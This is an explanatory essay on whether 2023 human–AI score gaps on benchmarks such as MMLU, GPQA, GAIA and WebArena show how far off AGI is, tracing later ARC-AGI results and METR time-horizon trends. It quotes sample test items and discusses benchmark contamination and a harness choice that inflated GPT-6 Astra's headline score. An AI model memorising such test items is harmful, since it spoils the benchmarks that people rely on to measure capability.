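# Whether the gap between human and AI scores on GPT-4-era benchmarks shows how far away AGI is

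## What the benchmarks of 2023 tested and how people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. The human baseline is the score of a group of people, who may be experts or ordinary adults, on some or all of the tasks. The gap is the human baseline minus the AI system's score, in percentage points.

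The usual reference systems in 2023 were two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 ran the first public version of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Later that year, users could attach add-ons called plugins that let GPT-4 browse the web, read files, run code or call other services. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the same report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

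Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though rival definitions set the bar higher or lower. Some of the benchmark papers of 2023 themselves linked scores on their tests to progress towards AGI. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) offered its test as a way to monitor progress towards "Expert AGI". *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) argued that the arrival of AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like those in its test.

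Five benchmarks matter most for this debate. MMLU, GPQA and MMMU are hard for most people because the questions require knowledge that takes years to learn. GAIA and WebArena are simple but tedious for people. Almost anyone with a web browser and some patience can do the tasks, and the hard part is completing many small steps without a mistake.

### Tests that are hard for most people

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, the oldest of the five. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects and range in difficulty from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. In one law question, a salesman ignores a warning sign, drives up a hermit's driveway and sets off a buried explosive, and the test taker must decide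 whether he can recover damages. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%.

The human baseline on MMLU depends almost entirely on which people it describes. Workers without special training, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online jobs), scored 34.5%, not far above guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, but did not give the test to a group of experts. They based the estimate on the 95th-percentile score for each underlying exam, which is about 87% for the medical licensing questions, and made an educated guess where an exam published no such figure. The estimate therefore describes a composite expert who ranks near the top in medicine, law, physics and every other subject at once, and such a person may not exist.

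GPT-3, the predecessor of both models, scored 43.9% in 2020. OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, with five sample questions and answers given before each real question. GPT-4 therefore scored 3.4 points below the estimate for experts and about 52 points above the online workers.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) was a harder test, which David Rein and colleagues designed so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which used the test, describes it as 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. In one sample question, the test taker must pick which of four energy differences, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, would make two quantum levels clearly distinguishable.

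Two groups of people then validated the questions. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, which was 26 points below the experts, slightly above the non-experts and only 14 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

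Many later comparisons use a subset called GPQA Diamond, but the 65% expert score is for the full set. Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection raises the expert score by construction, though it is less clear by how much. LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, gives 81.3% for expert validators on Diamond, while a UK government evaluation page titled *GPQA* gives an expert baseline of 69.7%. Those cannot be the same experts under the same conditions. Taken literally, the selection rule would put the validators at 100%, so either the rule was looser in practice or the scores come from other people. On either figure, comparing a model's Diamond score with the 65% understates expert performance.

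MMMU has 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Nearly all of them include an image, such as a chart, a medical scan, a sheet of music or a chemical structure, and about 94% are multiple choice. Yue and colleagues found that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, answered 55.7% of the main test set correctly. The humans answered only a smaller validation set of 900 questions, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4V's score on that set, 56.8%.

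The "human experts" were 90 college seniors, three for each subject, who could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The best result among them was 88.6%, the middle one 82.6% and the worst 76.2%. GPT-4V trailed the best students by about 32 points and the weakest by about 19. On the main test set, it answered 76.1% of the easy questions correctly but only 31.2% of the hard ones. Random guessing across the whole set scores 23.9%. Annotators reviewed 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

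Models have since passed 90% on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. One model passed 90% on Diamond in late 2025.

### Tests that are simple but tedious for people

A team from Meta, the AI company Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project released the GAIA benchmark in November 2023. Mialon and colleagues thought the field was wrong to keep seeking questions that were ever harder for humans, which language models kept solving. They instead wrote 466 questions like those someone might give an assistant, each with a single short answer that does not appear in plain text on the internet. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or a photograph.

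The questions have three levels, based on how many steps and tools each question's writer needed to answer it. Level 1 (146 questions) usually takes at most five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 (245 questions) takes roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 (75 questions) may take any number of steps and tools.

One Level 1 question concerns a clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018. How many people actually enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health? The annotator recorded every step of the solution:

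1. Search for the institutes on Google.
2. Open their website.
3. Type "h pylori acne" into its search box.
4. Restrict the results to clinical trials.
5. Open the matching trial.
6. Check that the dates are right.
7. Switch to the table view.
8. Scroll down to the enrollment figure, which is 90.

This took eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. (Eight steps is over the nominal limit for Level 1, but the team treated the limits as loose.) The solver needs no medical knowledge, but must open the right trial, notice the dates and copy the right line, and small error rates add up. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake will finish all eight correctly about 92% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure drops to 43%.

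Level 3 questions require more steps. One starts from a NASA picture of January 21, 2006, that shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. The solver has to identify the smaller astronaut, find out which astronaut group he belonged to, look up how long each member had spent in space by August 2023, and give the surname and minutes of the member with the least time, excluding those who never flew.

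A program compares only the final answer with the correct one, ignoring differences of format, and gives either full credit or none. The answer to the clinical trial question is 90, so a solver who answers 89 gets no credit, even after finding the right page. Because the questions are not multiple choice, blind guessing scores almost nothing, compared with 25% on GPQA.

GAIA's human baseline comes from the checking of its questions, when two new annotators independently answered each one. These annotators, the "ordinary people" of the GAIA comparison, were paid workers in the United States with no special expertise in the topics. Most had university degrees, so they were somewhat better educated than the general public. On the questions that passed the check, they answered 93.9% correctly at Level 1, 91.8% at Level 2 and 87.3% at Level 3, taking about 7, 11 and 18 minutes on average.

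GPT-4 alone, with no access to the web, answered 9.1%, 2.6% and 0% of the questions at the three levels. By comparison, people who typed the questions into a search engine and read only the first page of results found 7.4% of the answers at Level 1 and none at the higher levels. With plugins, GPT-4 scored 30.3%, 9.7% and 0%. The plugins had no programming interface at the time, so the researchers entered the questions into ChatGPT by hand. They called the result an "oracle" estimate because they also picked what they judged to be the best tools for each question. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 14.4% at Level 1 and 0.4% at Level 2, although Mialon and colleagues suspected that its low scores were partly due to how it prompted the model.

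The GAIA team did not test GPT-3.5. *MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 4.3%, 1.9% and 2.1% at Levels 1, 2 and 3 on the 300 questions whose answers the GAIA team keeps private. Its overall score of 2.67% is eight correct answers out of 300. GPT-3.5's apparent lead over GPT-4 at Level 3 is one question.

The well-known figure of 15% for GPT-4 with plugins is an average over levels of very different sizes:

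(146 × 30.3 + 245 × 9.7 + 75 × 0) / 466 ≈ 14.6

More than half of the questions are at Level 2. If the three levels had been the same size, the same performance would have averaged 13.3%, and on Level 1 alone the score was 30%. The 77-point gap to the human average of 92% also combines different gaps, of 64, 82 and 87 points on the three levels. The 15% therefore depends on how many questions the team happened to write at each level, though that doesn't make it wrong.

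WebArena tests whether a system can carry out tasks on websites, rather than search for an answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories to see what they used the web for. They then built working copies of four common kinds of site: an online shop, a discussion forum, a platform for sharing code and software for managing a shop's content. They added a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia. The benchmark has 812 tasks in everyday language. In one, the system must find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan an efficient route between them and write the route into a file on the code platform. A program checks whether the system completed the task, regardless of how it did so. A few tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so.

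Five graduate students in computer science tried 170 of the tasks and completed 78.2%, averaging just under two minutes each. They were not typical web users, but they still misread requests (for example, by giving a distance instead of a travel time) and left answers incomplete. GPT-3.5 completed 8.8% at best. GPT-4 first completed 11.7%, when instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, but it gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction it completed 14.4%, the figure people usually quote.

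### The scores side by side

The table measures each gap against the first group of people in its row. The GAIA gap uses the score for GPT-4 with plugins. A dash marks a missing score. GPT-3.5 has no MMMU score because it could not take images.

| Benchmark | People | Guessing | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Experts, estimated: 89.8%; untrained online workers: 34.5% | 25% | 70.0% | 86.4% | 3 |
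| GPQA, full set | Experts with or pursuing a PhD: 65%; skilled non-experts with web access: 34% | 25% | – | 39% | 26 |
| MMMU, validation set | College seniors, best: 88.6%; worst: 76.2% | 22% | – | 56.8% (GPT-4V) | 32 |
| WebArena | Computer science graduate students: 78.2% | – | 8.8% | 14.4% | 64 |
| GAIA, all levels | Non-expert annotators: 92% | – | 2.7% | 15% with plugins; 4% alone | 77 |
| GAIA, Level 1 | Non-expert annotators: 93.9% | – | 4.3% | 30.3% with plugins; 9.1% alone | 64 |
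| GAIA, Level 2 | Non-expert annotators: 91.8% | – | 1.9% | 9.7% with plugins; 2.6% alone | 82 |
| GAIA, Level 3 | Non-expert annotators: 87.3% | – | 2.1% | 0% with plugins; 0% alone | 87 |

GPT-4 came within 3 points of top exam takers on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, but it usually failed at GAIA tasks such as looking up an enrollment figure on a government website, even when researchers chose its tools. A person who did that well on the exams would surely be able to look up the figure. Compared with people without special training, GPT-4 scored 52 points higher on MMLU and 77 points lower on GAIA. Anyone in 2023 who estimated the distance to AGI from one of these benchmarks would therefore have reached a very different answer depending on which one they used.

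## The view that a wide gap on tasks easy for people means AGI is far off

Some researchers considered the GAIA gap especially important. Mialon and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tied AGI to robustness on simple tasks and also gave an economic reason to care about that robustness. They argued that a system that fails 1% of the time still needs human supervision, unlike one that never fails, so a tiny difference in score can separate two very different technologies. As an example, they cited self-driving cars, which had been held back by unpredictable failures in common situations.

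The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader case in 2023, after DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg wrote that AGI was "not too far off". Marcus distrusted benchmark scores because the answers may have been in a model's training data. He pointed instead to ordinary abilities for which no good benchmark existed. He doubted that any AI was close to people at coping with odd situations on the road, answering questions about a film it had just watched, summarizing a text without inventing things, or learning the rules of chess from a short explanation. Marcus wrote that what would make an AGI general is "the ability to cope with new things", which he thought current AI lacked. He also borrowed LeCun's image of AI as "stuck on an off-ramp", meaning that faster progress in the same direction would not bring AGI closer.

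### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, explained why failure at an easy task might be better evidence than success at a hard one. He separated skill, which is how well a system does a given task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, but its skill at that task is little evidence of how it would handle anything else.

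He used chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely assume that the same person could learn many other things. A chess program's skill comes from the intelligence of its programmers, and the program can only play chess.

Chollet's formal definition is long, but at its core it averages one ratio over a range of tasks:

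difficulty of generalization / (priors + experience)

The numerator measures how far a task differs from what the system has already seen. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after fifty million. They have equal skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

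On this account, GPT-4's MMLU score is weak evidence of intelligence because its training text covered the same subjects many times. Failure on a task that requires little knowledge is much stronger evidence that something is missing. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the underlying definition. It grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

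### From the gap to the distance

The argument from the 2023 gaps to a distant AGI has four steps:

1. An AGI would score about as well as people on tasks that almost anyone can do.
2. GPT-4 scored far worse than people on such tasks.
3. So GPT-4 was not AGI.
4. So AGI was far off.

Step 3 follows from the first two if the tests gave GPT-4 a fair chance. Step 4 does not follow, because the first three steps concern what one system could do in 2023, while the fourth concerns how long it would take people to build a different one. Similarly, a five-year-old who can't read may be reading within the year, so the inability alone doesn't show how far off reading is.

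Step 4 needs another premise, either that wide gaps close slowly or that the gap exposes a missing ability that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) will not supply. The first is a question about the track record of benchmarks in general. The off-ramp image implies the second, and Chollet still held a version of it in 2025, when the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* began, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text.

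Mialon and colleagues, who created GAIA, offered neither premise. They wrote that their test left a lot of room for improvement "in the coming months and perhaps years", and they read GPT-4's gains from plugins as a sign of how much more tools could add. Anyone who cited the 15% score as proof that AGI was far off had to supply those premises themselves.

A blog post on a 2023 contest built around Chollet's puzzles did conclude from such a gap that strong forms of AGI were nowhere near. It noted that language models were passing professional exams, while the best contest entry had scored only 30%. It also acknowledged that a future language model might do much better.

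### How the missing-faculty premise fared on the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed those puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), to test how efficiently a system learns rather than how skilled it is. They are therefore the fairest test of whether AI lacked an ability that scaling could not supply.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. In an easy puzzle, each input might show scattered shapes, and each output the same shapes dropped to the bottom of the grid. The puzzles require only basic notions, such as what counts as an object, and each has its own rule, so remembering old solutions should not help. People average about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a technical report from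 the nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to run the tests.

Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 5% in 2024. Contest entries built specially for the puzzles did better. The 2020 winner reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best 2024 entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own weights on a puzzle's examples before answering.

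Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but not on the test puzzles. o3 was a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Chollet said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that was "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024).

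Chollet was right about scaling, at least on this test. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to the foundation's report, so more pretraining alone never closed the gap. But OpenAI added the missing ability to the same kind of model only seven months after GPT-4o. The argument therefore also has to assume that nobody is about to find what is missing, which no benchmark score can establish.

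#### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released a harder set in the same format in March 2025. Its rules had more steps, and the average person took about five minutes per puzzle and solved 60% of them. The public version of OpenAI's o3 solved about 3%, though it had solved 53% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its medium setting. A forum post that April cited the result as strong evidence against AGI in the near future. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on the harder set, at under $14 per puzzle.

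The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from training on data similar to the test. The test encodes colors as numbers, and its instructions to the models mention neither ARC nor which number stands for which color. Yet Gemini 3 correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. A company can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Gemini's use of the correct color code shows that its training included ARC material, but not how much that material contributed to its 84.6% score.

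A different objection, from *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that Chollet's approach may tie intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that a score measures only aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies to low scores as well as high ones, so it's unclear why a score of 3% should have shown how far away general intelligence was if a score of 84.6% does not show general intelligence.

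#### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects. The private games used for official scores are deliberately different from the public ones, so that training on similar games should help less.

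The score rewards learning from few actions. For each completed level, it squares the ratio of human to AI actions:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 therefore gets 1% for the level, and one that needs twice as many as people gets 25%. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15, and later levels count for more. The harsh formula does not fully explain the low first results. In a game with five levels, a model that finished only the easy first level at human speed would still get 6.7%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.5% overall.

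The human figure of 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that the average person finished every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the benchmark's creators took AI models' low scores as a sign of how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. At the start of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. On September 3, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

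That last number depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers between moves and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. With the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. With it, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower cost ($18,817 instead of $26,098). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the change of harness only in a footnote. Sol had used the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

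The adapter probably doesn't discredit the higher score. People who play a game remember what they were thinking a move ago, and OpenAI states that its settings do not target this test. A harness with built-in strategies would give more reason to doubt a score. In the foundation's early trials, one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Still, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

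With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more action-efficient even after AI could finish the games. But the number of actions is only one measure of efficiency. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game if the bill covers the 55 games in that test set. Chollet's 2019 ratio also takes into account what a system knew beforehand, and Astra knew an enormous amount. The game designers tried to make such knowledge useless, but it's hard to tell how well they succeeded.

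| Version | Released | People | Early score | Later score | Release to later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 30 seconds per puzzle | GPT-3: 0% (2020); GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3: 75.7% to 87.5% (December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% on average | o3: 3% (April 2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (early 2026) | Under 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least 2 of 10 people finished each game | GPT-5.5: 0.43% (May 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter (September 2026) | 5 months |

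By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had, like Astra, passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That table gives Astra's score with an adapter, so the other top scores may depend on adapters too. Smaller models scored far lower. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so success on the puzzles does not automatically carry over to the games.

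### Easy tasks that nobody has written yet

Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance. He felt vindicated that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long advocated. But he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and thought the key question was how robust the new ability would be.

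A defender of the original view can therefore reply that AGI will have arrived only when nobody can invent new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, the gap on a fixed test is the wrong one to watch, because every fixed test gets solved eventually, perhaps with the help of training aimed at it. The foundation's report similarly describes the purpose of the ARC series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target".

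This test of whether AGI has arrived has two strengths. Companies can't train on tasks that don't exist yet, and a single new task that people find easy and the AI fails is enough to refute a premature claim. The test may be too strict, since a system could transform most work while still failing at some odd game that any child can play. It is also hard to be sure that a system has passed, because the people inventing new tasks might only have run out of ideas.

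However, the criterion does not show when AGI will arrive. It gives only a yes or no at any given moment, and a "no" is compatible with a wait of five months or fifty years. The width of the newest gap does not show how long the wait will be either. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% in May 2026 left about as wide a gap as a test can show, and four months later Astra had closed most of it, even with the standard harness.

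The first version lasted five years, the second under one, and the third five months. Three data points are very few for predicting a date, and the times depend on how hard the designers made each test and how much effort companies put into beating it. If each new test did last half as long as the one before, the supply of easy tasks would run out within months. The trend is better evidence against a long wait than for any particular date. Chollet seems to have drawn a similar lesson. After the Astra result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

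ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version then repeats the process. Most people would find either very hard, so a low AI score would not show the kind of gap that GAIA measured in 2023, between people and AI on tasks that are easy for people.

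## The view that the speed of progress matters more than the width of the gap

A forecast needs the rate of progress as well as the current score. On MMLU, the gap between the model's score and the estimated expert score shrank from 46 points with GPT-3 in 2020 to 3 points with GPT-4 in March 2023. The width of the 2020 gap alone did not show how quickly it was closing, and those who put speed first see no reason to read GPT-4's 15% on GAIA any differently.

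Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew the best-known picture of that speed in 2021 and updated it in 2023, in *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of the company Contextual AI. Their chart puts every benchmark on the same scale:

(score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so each curve begins at −1 and reaches human level at 0. GAIA would start at −1 with GPT-4's 15%, and a system that scored 53.5% would be at −0.5, halfway to human level. GPQA would also start at −1, although its gap was only a third as wide. Because every gap is scaled to the same width, the curves show only how quickly each one closed.

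Models took many years to match people on older tests of image and speech recognition. They matched people on GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year, and on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, even sooner. Researchers responded with much harder tests, on which models closed the gap slightly more slowly, though still far faster than on the image and speech tests. Kiela and colleagues concluded that the field needed better benchmarks, but did not forecast AGI.

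### From trends to a date for AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast of AGI on the speed of progress in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Over the four years between them, he estimated, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms had each grown roughly threefold a year, and better ways of using the models had brought further gains. If these trends continued, another jump of the same size would follow by 2027, and he called AGI by then "strikingly plausible". The argument works only if the same growth in inputs produces the same growth in ability again, and if one such jump from the level of a smart high-school student is enough to reach AGI.

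In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that AI is improving quickly on nearly every kind of task anyone has measured, and is only a couple of years behind on work whose quality is hard to check. He concludes that four more years of the existing trends would probably produce superhuman AI at many of these hard-to-check tasks. He adds that AI might also discover more efficient ways of learning, which could shorten the wait to as little as a year.

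Both arguments depend on a measure that stays useful over a long period. Once models score near a benchmark's ceiling, it can't record further progress, and models now reach that point on most benchmarks too soon for the scores to show a long trend.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. A statistical model estimates the ability of every AI system and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, describes the method in full.

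Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B scores 60% on the hard test and never takes the easy one. The scores can be compared by converting them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Model A's scores become 2.2 and −0.8, so the hard test is 3 units harder. Model B's 60% becomes 0.4, about 1.25 units above A's score on the same test. If both tests separate strong from weak models equally sharply, B should score about 97% on the easy test. With enough such overlaps, Epoch can link a model from 2023 to one from 2026 even if they share no benchmark.

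Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Separate indices for mathematics and software put Astra at 170 and 164, and Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

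The ECI shows which way the frontier is moving and roughly how fast, but no number on it corresponds to AGI. People are hard to place on it because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, while others are the reverse, so no single order of difficulty suits both. Its points also aren't equal steps in capability. *General capability* compares them to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A straight line on the ECI may partly result from how Epoch built the scale.

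### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, chose a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in that unit, that it completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

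METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

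log-odds of success = slope × log₂(horizon / human time)

When the human time equals the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope determines how much the odds of success fall each time task length doubles.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same curve held to 99%, the horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, but the rough figure matters if, as Mialon and colleagues argue, a 1% failure rate still requires a human supervisor.

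On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. It also can't replace two hours of an employee's work, because the people METR times are new to each problem and take longer than someone who already knows the project.

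### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Extending the trend back to March 2023 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about five minutes. The GAIA questions took people between 7 and 18 minutes on average, so GPT-4's failures on them are roughly what one would expect, although METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and horizons differ greatly between fields.

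Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the figure for models released since 2023 was 131 days.

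By then the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure precisely. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often estimated how long those took humans instead of measuring it. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

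METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest of these tasks are still estimates.

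Errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time less than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias the analysis did not test.

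Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the fast growth just after it required little improvement in ability. Today's models are well past that range, which makes their more recent doublings better evidence of progress.

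### Turning a doubling time into a date

An extrapolation requires a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

In March 2025, a forecaster could have estimated when AI would progress from 50-minute tasks to a 40-hour work week, which is 48 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take until mid-2028, while at the faster rate of one every four months, which rested on much less data, it would take until January 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the first forecast was almost two years late and the second was a few months late.

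The table starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and uses three of the reported doubling times. A work month is 167 hours and a work year is 2,000. The rows for 80% and 99% assume that success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5.

| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | November 2027 | May 2027 | April 2027 |
| Work year, 50% success | December 2029 | September 2028 | May 2028 |
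| Work year, 80% success | May 2031 | July 2029 | February 2029 |
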